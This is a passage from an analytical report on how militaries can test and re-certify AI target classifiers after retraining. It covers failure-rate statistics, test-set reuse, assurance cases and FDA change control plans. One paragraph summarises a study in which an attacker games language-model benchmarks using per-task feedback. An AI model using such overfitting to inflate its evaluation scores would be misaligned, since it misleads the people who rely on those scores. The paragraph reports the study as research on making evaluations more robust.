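Still, AMMO's updates are the kind that causes the most flips in the research. In the autumn 2023 exercise, the Navy trained new models on an expanded set of threats, which probably meant adding classes. A model newly trained to recognise an Iranian mine might have become worse at recognising a Russian one. Sailors review images from the drones, but the software now does most of the searching, and missions use ten fewer sailors. If sailors look mainly at what the model flags, they will rarely see a mine that it has stopped recognising.

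The Navy's AI strategy of July 2026 puts speed first. Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains that the strategy's main measure is how long naval forces take to turn raw data into an effect on operations. A six-day update cycle leaves enough time to compare the old and new models image by image, since a computer can run 10,000 stored images through both in hours. For each update, the Navy could report how long it took and how many previously recognised mines the new model misses, without revealing which mines they were.

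## How much new testing does a changed model need?

Testers can set an upper limit on a new model's failure rate in flight by counting failures in fresh trials, but not by comparing it with the old model on stored images. For a rare and dangerous error, they need thousands of trials per release, more than weapons ranges could supply every quarter. They can reduce that number by counting the old model's record as partial evidence, though it deserves less weight than its length suggests.

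### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the authority will approve a release of the invented fleet's classifier only if it labels a bus as a missile launcher in at most 1 of every 1,000 encounters. Testers show it n buses, and it labels none of them as a missile launcher. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ.

The testers want a model with a failure rate of 0.001 to pass by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a confidence level C of 95 per cent. They set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

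n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

The result is 2,994.2, so the air force needs 2,995 trials without a failure. If all 120 quarterly releases had to pass separately, it would need 359,400 trials. A limit ten times stricter would require about ten times as many.

Good models often fail this test. A classifier that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Testers can design the test to allow one failure, but they then need 4,742 trials.

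### What counts as a trial

The formula assumes that trials are independent, meaning the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in the next. Frames from one video break this assumption. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes 3,000 pictures of the same bus in 100 seconds, and a model that gets the first one right will probably get most of the others right.

Statisticians correct for similar results within an encounter by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ measures the similarity from 0 to 1. If testers film 30 buses for 100 frames each and ρ is 0.5, their 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 59 independent trials.

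*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that a classifier's successive decisions may depend on one another, so treating them as independent is at best an approximation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes how an assessor can include doubt about independence in the confidence bound.

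Trials must also be representative, meaning they include each condition about as often as crews meet it. Suppose a tenth of all encounters happen in snow, and the classifier fails on one bus in 20 in snow but never in other conditions. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 200, five times the limit, but it would pass any number of trials held in summer.

Testers also need to record the type of each error. Four errors in 50,000 decisions could mean the model labelled four buses as launchers or four launchers as buses. Salako and Muhammad found that records without this detail can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious.

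Live trials cannot meet these demands. At ten encounters a day, testers would need 300 days for one release, but the air force would replace that release after about 90. Testing all 120 releases would take about 98 years. If each trial involved firing a missile, a single release would use up 2,995 missiles.

Ordinary flying would supply encounters much faster. If every aircraft met one bus per flight hour, the fleet would reach 2,995 encounters in about 18 days. But the release would already be in service by then, and someone would have to establish what each vehicle really was. One response is to limit a new release's use at first and widen it as evidence builds up. According to Salako and Muhammad, Bishop and colleagues have formulated this approach mathematically for driverless cars.

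### How far the old model's record can count

An assessor who knows the old model well can use that knowledge to assess the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how much an assessor can safely infer about a new system from an old one that does the same job in the same conditions. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs. It then finds the worst result among all the combinations of failure rates that fit those beliefs.

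In one of their examples, an assessor holds two beliefs before testing:

- The old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 uses. The assessor is 99 per cent sure of this.
- The new system is no worse than the old one. The assessor is 90 per cent sure of this.

The first belief has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the second a 10 per cent chance. In the worst case these chances do not overlap, which leaves an 89 per cent chance that both beliefs are right. The new system's failure rate is then at most 0.001, and the method assumes that it is exactly 0.001. With the remaining 11 per cent, the new system could have any failure rate z. After n trials without a failure, the expected failure rate is:

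(0.89 × 0.999ⁿ × 0.001 + 0.11 × (1 − z)ⁿ × z) / (0.89 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × (1 − z)ⁿ)

The method picks the z that gives the highest expected failure rate. After many clean trials, a very high z doesn't do this, because a system that bad would almost certainly have failed by then. After 1,000 clean trials, the worst z is about 0.002 and the expected failure rate is 0.00104.

Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 per cent as a cautious figure for the second belief when programmers have corrected a fault, because corrections are more likely to help than to harm. The last column uses that figure in their formula.

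| Clean trials of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate, if 90% sure it is no worse | The same, if 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.510 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The old record helps most when there are few new trials. After 1,000 clean trials, it makes little difference whether the assessor started out 90 or 50 per cent sure. Further trials hardly lower the expected failure rate, because it cannot fall below 0.001, the assessor's estimate for the old system.

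These expected rates are averages, so they can't be compared directly with the zero-failure rule's 95 per cent confidence. The same worst-case reasoning can also produce a confidence level, though. An assessor who was 90 per cent sure at the start would need 853 clean trials to be 95 per cent confident of a failure rate of at most 1 in 500, compared with 1,497 under the zero-failure rule. For the original limit of 1 in 1,000, no number of trials would be enough under this reasoning, because the 11 per cent of doubt could all fall on a failure rate just above the limit, which tests cannot distinguish from the limit. The assessor would have to use the zero-failure rule instead, which needs 2,995 trials.

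An assessor can get below this floor by arguing that the old system might never fail. If the assessor is 50 per cent sure of that, 1,000 trials without a failure reduce the expected failure rate to 0.00036. That argument is sometimes plausible for a short program that engineers have checked line by line. It seems hard to make for the fleet's classifier, which mislabels about 4 per cent of its test images.

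Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic to assume a new system is exactly as reliable as the old one and then update that estimate with new tests, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, this shortcut gives an expected failure rate of about 0.00008 after 10,000 trials without a failure, while the conservative method gives 0.00014.

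The air force would also need test evidence to support its confidence in the old model. Under the zero-failure rule, being 99 per cent sure of a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 trials without a failure. If the air force then compared each release only with the one before, the worst-case doubt about the original limit would grow from 1 per cent to 11, then 21, and after ten releases, or two and a half years, no guaranteed confidence would be left. It would do better to test one version thoroughly every few years and compare the releases in between with that version.

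The weakest part of the argument is the figure of 90 per cent confidence that the new model is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers arbitrarily and knew of no case in which an assessor had quantified this belief. Developers' good intentions are weak evidence for it, because retraining can introduce negative flips, which are errors on inputs the old model handled correctly.

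Similar mathematics applies when the model stays the same but the conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a driverless car that has driven safely through the winter and is about to drive in the same city in summer. They assumed 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provided as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer scenarios, and further winter scenarios added less and less.

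Testers could likewise count old trials of a frozen classifier at about an eighth of their value when it moves to another region, if they have good reason to think the new region is no harder. That belief would have been wrong when Project Maven's models went from Afghanistan to the Philippines. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so their figure does not apply to a retrained model.

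### Comparing the two models image by image

A paired comparison can provide some evidence that a new model is no worse than the old one. In the earlier example, the fleet's new classifier corrected 250 of the old one's mistakes and made 150 new ones. Both models were right or both were wrong on each of the other 9,600 images, so those images can't be used to tell which model is better.

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation in 1947. If the two models were equally accurate, corrections (b) and new mistakes (c) would be about equally common. The test measures how far they are from equal:

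(b − c)² / (b + c) = (250 − 150)² / 400 = 25

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 25 less than once in a million. The new model is almost certainly more accurate on images like these.

Pairing also reduces the number of images needed. At the same rates of corrections and new mistakes, the difference would reach the 5 per cent threshold with about 1,540 images. If testers used a separate set for each model, they would need about 3,300 images per model.

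The test works less well for rare vehicles. Suppose the new model gets five ambulances wrong that the old one got right, and corrects none. If the models were equally good, a result this lopsided in either direction would still happen about 6 per cent of the time, so it would not be statistically significant. A team that relied only on the significance threshold would dismiss the five new errors. It should examine those five pictures and collect more pictures of ambulances.

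### Can a test set last for decades?

Even a good test lets some bad models through. If 20 unacceptable releases each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

This would happen even if testers used new images every time, but they can offset it by requiring 5,989 clean trials instead of 2,995. Each unacceptable release would then have a 0.25 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that any of the 20 passed would be about 5 per cent.

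Reusing the same images makes matters worse, because developers learn from each result. If a release fails, they try something else and may end up with a model that suits those images. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set can never again be a true test set in the strictest sense once information from it has reached the developers. In theory, a developer could heavily exploit a test set after relatively few attempts.

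In practice, reusing test data has done less harm than this suggests. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers have published hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs. When a team collected new test images by the same procedure, models that did better on the old images generally also did better on the new ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes the harm from reuse in these experiments as "limited to non-existent".

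In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose the training settings either on separate data, as textbooks recommend, or on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated the scores on all five benchmarks. But on the three they report in most detail, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

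This is more reassuring for someone choosing the best of several models than for an authority that has to enforce a fixed limit. On the new ImageNet images, the models kept their ranking, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 per cent. Fregonara and colleagues report that most of that drop came from a difference between the old and new images, not from reuse. Whatever caused the drop, a classifier that met its limit only on the old images would still fail in the air. They also let each run try only 30 settings, and a developer could try far more over 120 releases.

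One explanation for the mild effects of reusing a test is that developers mostly respond to clear improvements on the best score so far, so they learn little from each test. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found that this protection weakens when a test reports many scores instead of one. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting random combinations of existing models and learning from the feedback. The attacker finished first on the reused test but not on held-out data in 49 per cent of trials when given only overall scores, and in 95 per cent when given a score for each task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

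An air force needs separate scores for ambulances, snow and each region. Its testers could keep these scores to themselves and tell the developers only whether a release passed, but failures would then be harder to fix.

*Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets and giving each one to the developers after it has been used. If the fleet's testers changed sets every year, they would need 30 sets over the fleet's life, or 89,850 independent encounters with buses instead of 359,400. Developers would get the old images, with full details of the errors, a year late. Each new set would also include new vehicles.

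### What the Pentagon asks for

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of systems with AI. The office of the chief weapons tester issued it five months before the Pentagon halved that office's staff. It applies mainly to supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning, so it would cover the fleet's classifier but not an agent that learned to fly by trial and error.

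The manual separates the data that developers and testers share from an independent test set. Developers never see the independent set, which shares no images with the other data. It must include both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and it should grow over time. If testers also withhold detailed results from developers, these rules prevent much of the loss of reliability that comes from reusing a test set.

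Testers also have to define what makes a test adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test images differ from the training images, and whether the test images contain the same combinations of features as the operating environment. A test set with many images of snow and many of buses, but none of buses in snow, would score poorly on the second measure.

Testing continues after the system enters service. Programme managers must set criteria for when to test again, and testers must support a re-evaluation when an update or drift changes performance. The manual also calls for timely detection of drift and a way to return to an earlier version. It leaves the number of trials to each programme and sets no limit on how often testers may reuse an independent test set.

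*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many test methods from machine-learning research are inadequate for Pentagon programmes because different organisations build and test the systems. To narrow the gap between developers and testers, the Department of Defense manual has programmes secure access to training data, trained weights and training methods in their contracts.

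The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) covers testing during development. It states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components and recommends evaluating them continuously from the start of development.

The guidebook also recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately. A learned model can do well at two brightness levels and fail at one between them, so the guidebook suggests searching for failures, using each result to choose the next test. Results from this search cannot go into the zero-failure formula, because testers picked the cases for being difficult.

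For worst cases, the guidebook also points to formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Engineers might prove, for example, that no change in brightness of up to 2 per cent can alter the label the model gives a particular image. Such a proof covers every change within that range, which no number of trials could do. But it applies only to that image and that kind of change, and engineers would have to repeat it for each new set of weights.

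### Can simulation replace live trials?

A simulator could produce 2,995 encounters with buses in a night, and it can include situations too dangerous to stage. The Department of Defense manual encourages using simulators this way, but testers must first check how faithfully the simulator represents the system and its surroundings. The department's guidebook similarly has testers ask whether synthetic data are "operationally equivalent to real data".

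That standard is hard to meet. Accuracy fell by more than a tenth on the new ImageNet test, even though both the new and original sets were real photographs and the team had carefully copied the original procedure. Simulated images could easily differ from camera images more than those two sets differed from each other.

The zero-failure rule also gives the number of live trials needed to validate a simulator. Testers could stage live encounters, reproduce each one in the simulator, and count the cases where the model fails in one but not the other. To be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree in at most 1 case in 1,000, they would need 2,995 matched live trials without a disagreement, no matter how many more trials they ran in the simulator alone.

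Validation would still be worthwhile if testers could validate the simulator once for all 120 releases, but a simulator that works well for one model may mislead them about the next. Shaya's radar network had partly learned to recognise the ground, so simulated ground could change its classifications while barely affecting a model that relied on the vehicle's shape. Testers would therefore need at least some new matched trials after each retraining.

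Research on driverless cars faces related difficulties. When a safety monitor makes a car brake, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers reconstruct it in simulation. Salako and Muhammad caution that the result depends on the simulation model and may not be definitive. They also cite Zhao and colleagues, who call for a stronger statistical basis for claims about simulation fidelity and for deciding when to stop testing.

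Simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving they are rare. If a simulator search suggests that a new release mistakes buses for launchers at dusk in the rain, testers can fly that case first, and a few live flights may be enough to confirm the fault. If the simulator finds no faults, testers would still need thousands of live trials to show that failures are rare enough to meet the limit.

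## How can an assurance case be updated without starting again?

When a model changes, an air force has to test it again, but it can keep the parts of the assurance case that do not depend on the change, if it can identify them. After a patch or a move to a new processor, much of the case can often stay. After retraining, the air force can keep the structure of the argument but has to renew almost all the evidence about how the model behaves. Researchers have proposed ways to renew less of the evidence, but most have only been described on paper or tried in small demonstrations.

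### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols that shows how claims depend on evidence:

- Goals are claims, such as "the classifier meets its accuracy limit in snow".
- Strategies explain how several smaller goals together support a larger one.
- Solutions are the evidence at the bottom of the diagram, such as a test report.
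- Context describes the conditions in which a goal applies, such as the approved camera.
- Assumptions are statements that the argument relies on without proving them.
- Justifications give the reasons for thinking that a strategy or a piece of evidence is adequate.

Lines connect these elements, so if the air force replaces the camera, an engineer can find the context box that names it and follow the lines to the goals that depend on it. This method finds only the dependencies that someone has drawn.

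Engineers can also reuse an argument as a pattern, with blanks for each system's details. Patterns save effort, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

Safety researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the safety case while developers build the learned component. It has six stages, each with its own GSN pattern. Paterson and colleagues illustrate them with a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs.

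1. **Scoping.** Engineers work out what the whole system needs from the component. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, and must report a sign that does not exist in less than 1 per cent of frames.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these needs into measures that developers can test. The detector must reach a score of 0.90 on a scale that combines missed, false and misplaced detections, and must keep it up across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to signs.
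3. **Data.** They check that the images are relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. The example uses images from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so somebody has to remove the German signs that do not apply.
4. **Learning.** Developers record their choices in a log, test candidate models and select one. Several candidates may meet the requirements with different balances of missed and false detections.
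5. **Verification.** Testing independent of development shows whether the model works on new data. These data deliberately include many difficult but realistic cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model on its real hardware, repeat verification tests there if the conversion has altered the weights, and monitor whether their assumptions hold.

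A problem at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The deployment stage also applies to each update developers release. But Paterson and colleagues list as an open question how to monitor a component so that its requirements and test evidence stay valid throughout its life.

### Five changes to the fleet's classifier

A small case for the invented fleet could have this goal at the top: "In the approved conditions, crews can safely use the classifier's labels as one source among several." The context would name the camera, processor, flying heights, region and vehicle classes. The case would assume that a second source is usually available. Six smaller goals would support the top one:

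- Requirements: a limit of one bus in 1,000 labelled as a missile launcher, with similar limits for other mistakes, is strict enough for the way crews use the labels.
- Data: the images represent the approved conditions and carry correct labels.
- Training: the developers chose a suitable model, and it passed their own tests.
- Verification: independent tests show that the model meets the limits on new images.
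- Deployment: the model behaves in the aircraft as it did in those tests.
- Use: crews handle the labels properly, and monitoring reveals when conditions change.

The table runs five changes through this case.

| Change | Goals that stand | Goals that reopen | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to the code that resizes images | Requirements, training | Deployment; also data, verification and use if the model's inputs change | The weights are the same, but the numbers reaching them may differ |
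| New processor | Requirements, data, training | Verification, deployment, the monitoring part of use | Rounding, conversion or slower processing can alter labels and confidence scores |
| More training images of the same classes | Requirements | Data, training, verification, deployment, use | Any label may change, including labels that crews have learned to trust |
| New vehicle class | None in full | All six | New kinds of confusion need limits, and old images may show the new vehicle under another label |
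| New theatre of war, same weights | Training; deployment if the equipment still works within its tested limits | Requirements, data, verification, use | The vehicles, ground and mix of traffic no longer match the context |

A move to a new theatre reopens four of the six goals, but an inspector who compared only the weights would find nothing to reopen, because the move doesn't change them. Even the requirements may need revising, because a limit that was strict enough where launchers were common may be too loose where almost all the traffic is civilian.

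When a goal is reopened, some of its evidence may still be valid. For the patch, engineers can run stored camera images through the old and new code and compare the numbers that reach the model. If these match on a wide range of images, the model's test results probably still apply. After retraining on more images, the records of where the old images came from remain valid, but somebody has to check the new images and the balance of the enlarged set. If the air force adds a class for minibuses, labellers must also search the old pictures of buses for minibuses.

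### Deciding which goals to reopen

Picardi and colleagues call their approach transfer assurance, after transfer learning, in which developers keep part of a trained model and retrain the rest. Engineers start with a complete AMLAS case and design monitors to check its assumptions. For example, an accuracy of 87 per cent might be acceptable only because the system encounters a certain object about once in 10 hours. A counter can raise an alarm if the object becomes more common.

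After an alarm, or when developers want to improve the model, people assess how the alarm or proposed change affects the assurance case. They can sometimes restrict the system instead of retraining it, for instance by telling crews to ignore the labels in snow. If they retrain, they plan the training and the assurance work together, repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS, and update the monitors.

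It is difficult to decide which parts of the case a change affects. Picardi and colleagues suggest that developers may not need new assurance work for the layers they kept fixed, although retraining the other layers can change any label. They acknowledge that even a small change in the data can have unpredictable effects, and that they have no strategy yet for assuring only part of a model that learns in steps.

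They also argue that the work should be proportionate to the size of the change. That is reasonable for conventional software, but the size of a change to the training data is a poor guide to its effect on a model. It seems safer to treat the weights as one item and verify the whole model whenever any weight changes. The air force can still save effort by reusing requirements, test equipment, procedures and records of old data.

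Software could help engineers track which goals in an assurance case have reopened. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding machine-readable tags to the goals in a GSN diagram. The tags can mark evidence as deferred (to be supplied later), link a goal to a monitor, or estimate the cost of renewing evidence. If a monitor detects a broken assumption, the software reopens the linked goal. After an update, the software sorts the affected goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain goals in an order based on cost and importance to safety.

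Only the design phase of this framework exists so far. In that phase, when an engineer saves a changed list of properties, such as "the robot always slows down when radiation is high", a program checks them against a mathematical model of the system and redraws the argument with the new results. Abeywickrama and colleagues demonstrated this on an illustrative robot that inspects a nuclear store. Engineers still have to insert the tags by hand. The robot's modelled behaviour also consists of explicit rules, whereas the evidence for a vehicle classifier comes mostly from tests on images.

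A clear boundary around the learned component could limit how much of the assurance case a change affects. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend giving each component a contract that lists what the component may assume about its inputs and what its outputs must satisfy. If an updated component still meets its contract, engineers may need to reassess only that component. If the contract changes, several claims elsewhere in the assurance case may fail. Zheng and colleagues present this as a research agenda, and the rules for deciding how much to reassess do not exist yet.

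For the fleet, the contract might set a maximum error rate and a maximum delay for each label. Engineers would test every retrained version against both, but could leave the case for the cockpit display unchanged. The contract would have to set separate limits for the vehicles that matter most, because a retrained version could meet a limit on overall accuracy while making new mistakes on ambulances.

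### Arguing that an update is acceptable

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a reusable argument for systems that keep changing, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. The top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Four kinds of support go under it:

- The developers followed a formal procedure for making and reversing changes.
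- The new version shows no statistically significant decline from the old one on safety tests.
- Safety indicators from service stay within limits set beforehand.
- Records show that somebody checked and approved the updated case.

A comparison with the old version can easily miss a real decline if the test set is small. Suppose the old classifier recognised all 300 ambulances in a test set and the new one mislabels five. Five errors are too few to count as a statistically significant decline, but the result is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a model that misses up to about 3.5 per cent of such ambulances.

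A better claim would be that the decline is smaller than a stated margin. With a margin of 1 per cent, the new classifier would fail, and it would need to recognise all 300 ambulances to pass. Lee and colleagues use this kind of margin in another of their patterns, for comparing an AI system with an existing process that has no reliable right answers. The air force could use the same kind of margin for updates.

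*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which the Pentagon's AI office helped to write, describes a broader process. It divides the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. Retraining is treated as a modification that a programme must manage through set procedures for requesting, reviewing and verifying it. The programme must also reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks may have appeared. The framework does not define "major", so a programme could class every quarterly update as minor unless its own plan included a way to measure whether a change was major.

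### What researchers have tried on real systems

AMLAS has the most practical experience behind it, but most of that experience concerns building a case, not updating one.

| Method | Where researchers have applied it |
|---|---|
| AMLAS (Paterson and colleagues) | Systems for sepsis treatment, emergency braking, wildfire alerts and prostate cancer diagnosis |
| Transfer assurance (Picardi and colleagues) | Short examples, with no trial |
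| Tagged goals and renewed evidence (Abeywickrama and colleagues) | Design phase only, on an illustrative robot |
| Continuous-evolution pattern (Lee and colleagues) | An outline; their case study used a different pattern |
| Pentagon framework (Kapusta and colleagues) | A general process, with no worked application |
| Component contracts for local updates (Zheng and colleagues) | A research agenda |

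The case study was of an AI system that helps a government assess contract bids. It compared the system's scores with human reviewers' scores on 200 synthetic bids. The study shows that people can use Lee and colleagues' templates on a practical problem, but it did not involve maintaining an assurance case through a series of updates.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies on monitoring, auditing and documenting machine learning in use. Two of them, by Zeller and colleagues on railways and by Ayyildiz and colleagues on aviation, connect the software that builds and monitors models to the certification process. A change in operating conditions can then trigger the collection of new evidence and another safety evaluation, which the reviewers call continuous recertification. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes,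 and fewer tested them in realistic production settings or over long periods.

Everyday practice is further behind. One study in the review found that, across 53,925 open-source projects, developers had adopted simple tools for tracking experiments much more widely than tools for detecting drift or checking models after release. Armed forces may be more disciplined than open-source developers, but they would be starting with methods that few people have used for long.

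### Paperwork and confirmation bias

An assurance case that is updated automatically could become paperwork that nobody questions, as the Nimrod's safety case did even without automation. If software fills in new test results every quarter and every goal passes, reviewers have little reason to ask whether the goals are right.

The prostate cancer system shows why people need to keep asking whether they have missed a hazard. After deployment, its assessors found one missing from their original analysis: the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. They went back to the hazard analysis, at the start of the AMLAS process. Software that only repeated the existing tests might have reported no problem, because none of those tests covered this hazard.

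Still, a good argument for automation is that people are bad at keeping documents current. Nirujan and colleagues describe how documents written by hand after development soon stop matching the deployed system. A reasonable compromise is to let software collect results and flag missing evidence, while people decide whether the argument holds. Abeywickrama and colleagues likewise suggest automating low-impact claims and leaving high-stakes ones to people. Language models can also draft parts of a case quickly, but Lee and colleagues report that the drafts are often inaccurate or lack traceable evidence unless people review them.

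Confirmation bias is harder to fix with software. The people who update a case usually want the release to pass, so they may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Lee and colleagues see a particular risk when engineers explain why a system failed and argue that they have removed the cause. Suppose the fleet's classifier mislabels buses at dusk. The developers blame glare, add images with glare to the training data, and find that the new version does better on them. If the real cause was the long shadows, the new version would still mislabel buses at dusk.

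The developers could guard against this by first writing down rival explanations, testing each one, and setting the pass mark before they see any results. Even then, someone without a stake in the release should try to prove them wrong.

### What independent review could look like

Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or an accredited outside organisation check each case for completeness, consistency and authentic evidence. A registry would store the approved versions so that auditors could trace changes. The Pentagon framework also requires a review before a case is accepted, but Kapusta and colleagues leave developers to set out how reviewers will judge the system, and do not specify who should review it. An air force would have to settle both points itself, or developers could end up setting the criteria for judging their own systems.

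The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off work without reading the manufacturer's reports, so independence alone is not enough. For the invented fleet, reviewers could report to the approving authority instead of the programme manager. They would receive the model's weights, run the model on images the developers had never seen, and write the strongest case against approving the release. The developers would have to answer that case before the authority decided.

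Reviewers also need to know that the evidence belongs to the version in the aircraft. Some systems in the review by Nirujan and colleagues calculate a digital fingerprint from the training data, settings, code and weights, so a change to any of these changes the fingerprint. Others automatically block a release when required evidence is missing or fails a check. Such tools can take over routine checks, but a matching fingerprint does not show that the tests were good.

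The remaining work could still overwhelm auditors. Lee and colleagues warn of a continuous overload of evidence, and Nirujan and colleagues describe teams that ignore or switch off monitors after too many alerts they cannot act on. Suppose the fleet's full case contains 60 detailed goals and a reviewer needs two hours for each. One person could review the whole case in 120 hours each quarter, but if the air force had 50 such components, quarterly reviews would take 24,000 hours a year, or about 15 full-time reviewers.

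Reviewers could instead examine ten goals chosen at random from each case every quarter, which would take about a sixth of the time. They would have a 52 per cent chance of examining a particular flawed goal within a year and an 89 per cent chance within three years. Random checks are useful for finding long-standing problems, such as a requirement that was always too lenient. They are too slow for finding a fault in the latest weights, because the fleet would go through 12 versions in those three years. Each release would still need its own independent tests, and a new vehicle class or theatre of war would justify a review of the whole case.

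## Can future changes be approved in advance, or the learned part be fenced in?

Few air forces could fully review every update separately. An authority could reduce the work by approving future changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass. Engineers could also fence in the learned component with a simple monitor that takes over before the component endangers the aircraft. American regulators already approve some updates to medical AI in advance, and F-16 fighters have carried a similar monitor since 2014. Advance approval works better for routine updates than for responses to unexpected enemy actions. A monitor is much better at keeping the aircraft flying safely than at preventing errors in target recognition.

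### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The median wait was 162 days for the AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024 (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). By then, the invented fleet would be close to its second new classifier.

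Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer may choose to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without another application. The current guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency first finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025.

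Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale (2025), in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the slides for an FDA webinar, explain the three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications covers what will change. It lists a few specific changes and explains whether people or software will make them, and whether every device will get the same update.
- The modification protocol covers how. It sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
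- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The protocol replaces most of the later reviews, so the FDA asks for a lot of detail. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace, so that small losses in performance don't add up unnoticed. It also checks that the update has not harmed abilities it was not meant to change. If a version misses a pass mark because of the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

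A plan generally can't cover changes to what a device is for. One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Under a plan, the manufacturer could retrain it to reduce false alarms, provided it still detected instability about as well as the original. Healthcare Dive reported that retraining it to predict instability would need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a similar boundary for a tool that helps doctors examine skin lesions. A plan could extend the tool to more smartphones with good enough cameras, but not to thermal images or to use by patients.

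Most changes to the plan itself also need a new application. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

### A plan for the invented fleet

An air force could agree on a similar plan when it first certifies the classifier. The table applies the FDA's approach to some possible changes.

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Why |
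|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer images of the same vehicle classes | Yes | The purpose and the pass marks stay the same |
| New camera within stated limits | Yes | Engineers can specify and test the limits in advance |
| New class for minibuses | Perhaps | The authority would have to set limits for minibuses beforehand |
| Recognising boats | Probably not | This is a new function |
| Use in a drone that chooses its own targets | No | No crew would check the labels |

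Such a plan would fill a gap in aviation rules, because neither the Military Aviation Authority nor EASA has a set procedure for replacing one frozen model with a retrained one. In the United States, it could also help settle when a changed autonomous weapon needs a new senior review under Directive 3000.09. If the first approval covered a plan with numerical limits, testers could check whether an update stayed within them.

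### How manufacturers have used these plans

Almarie and colleagues found plans for future changes in only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. The agency didn't finalise its guidance until that December, so later figures may be higher. The count doesn't measure how many manufacturers have used their plans or whether the updated devices work well.

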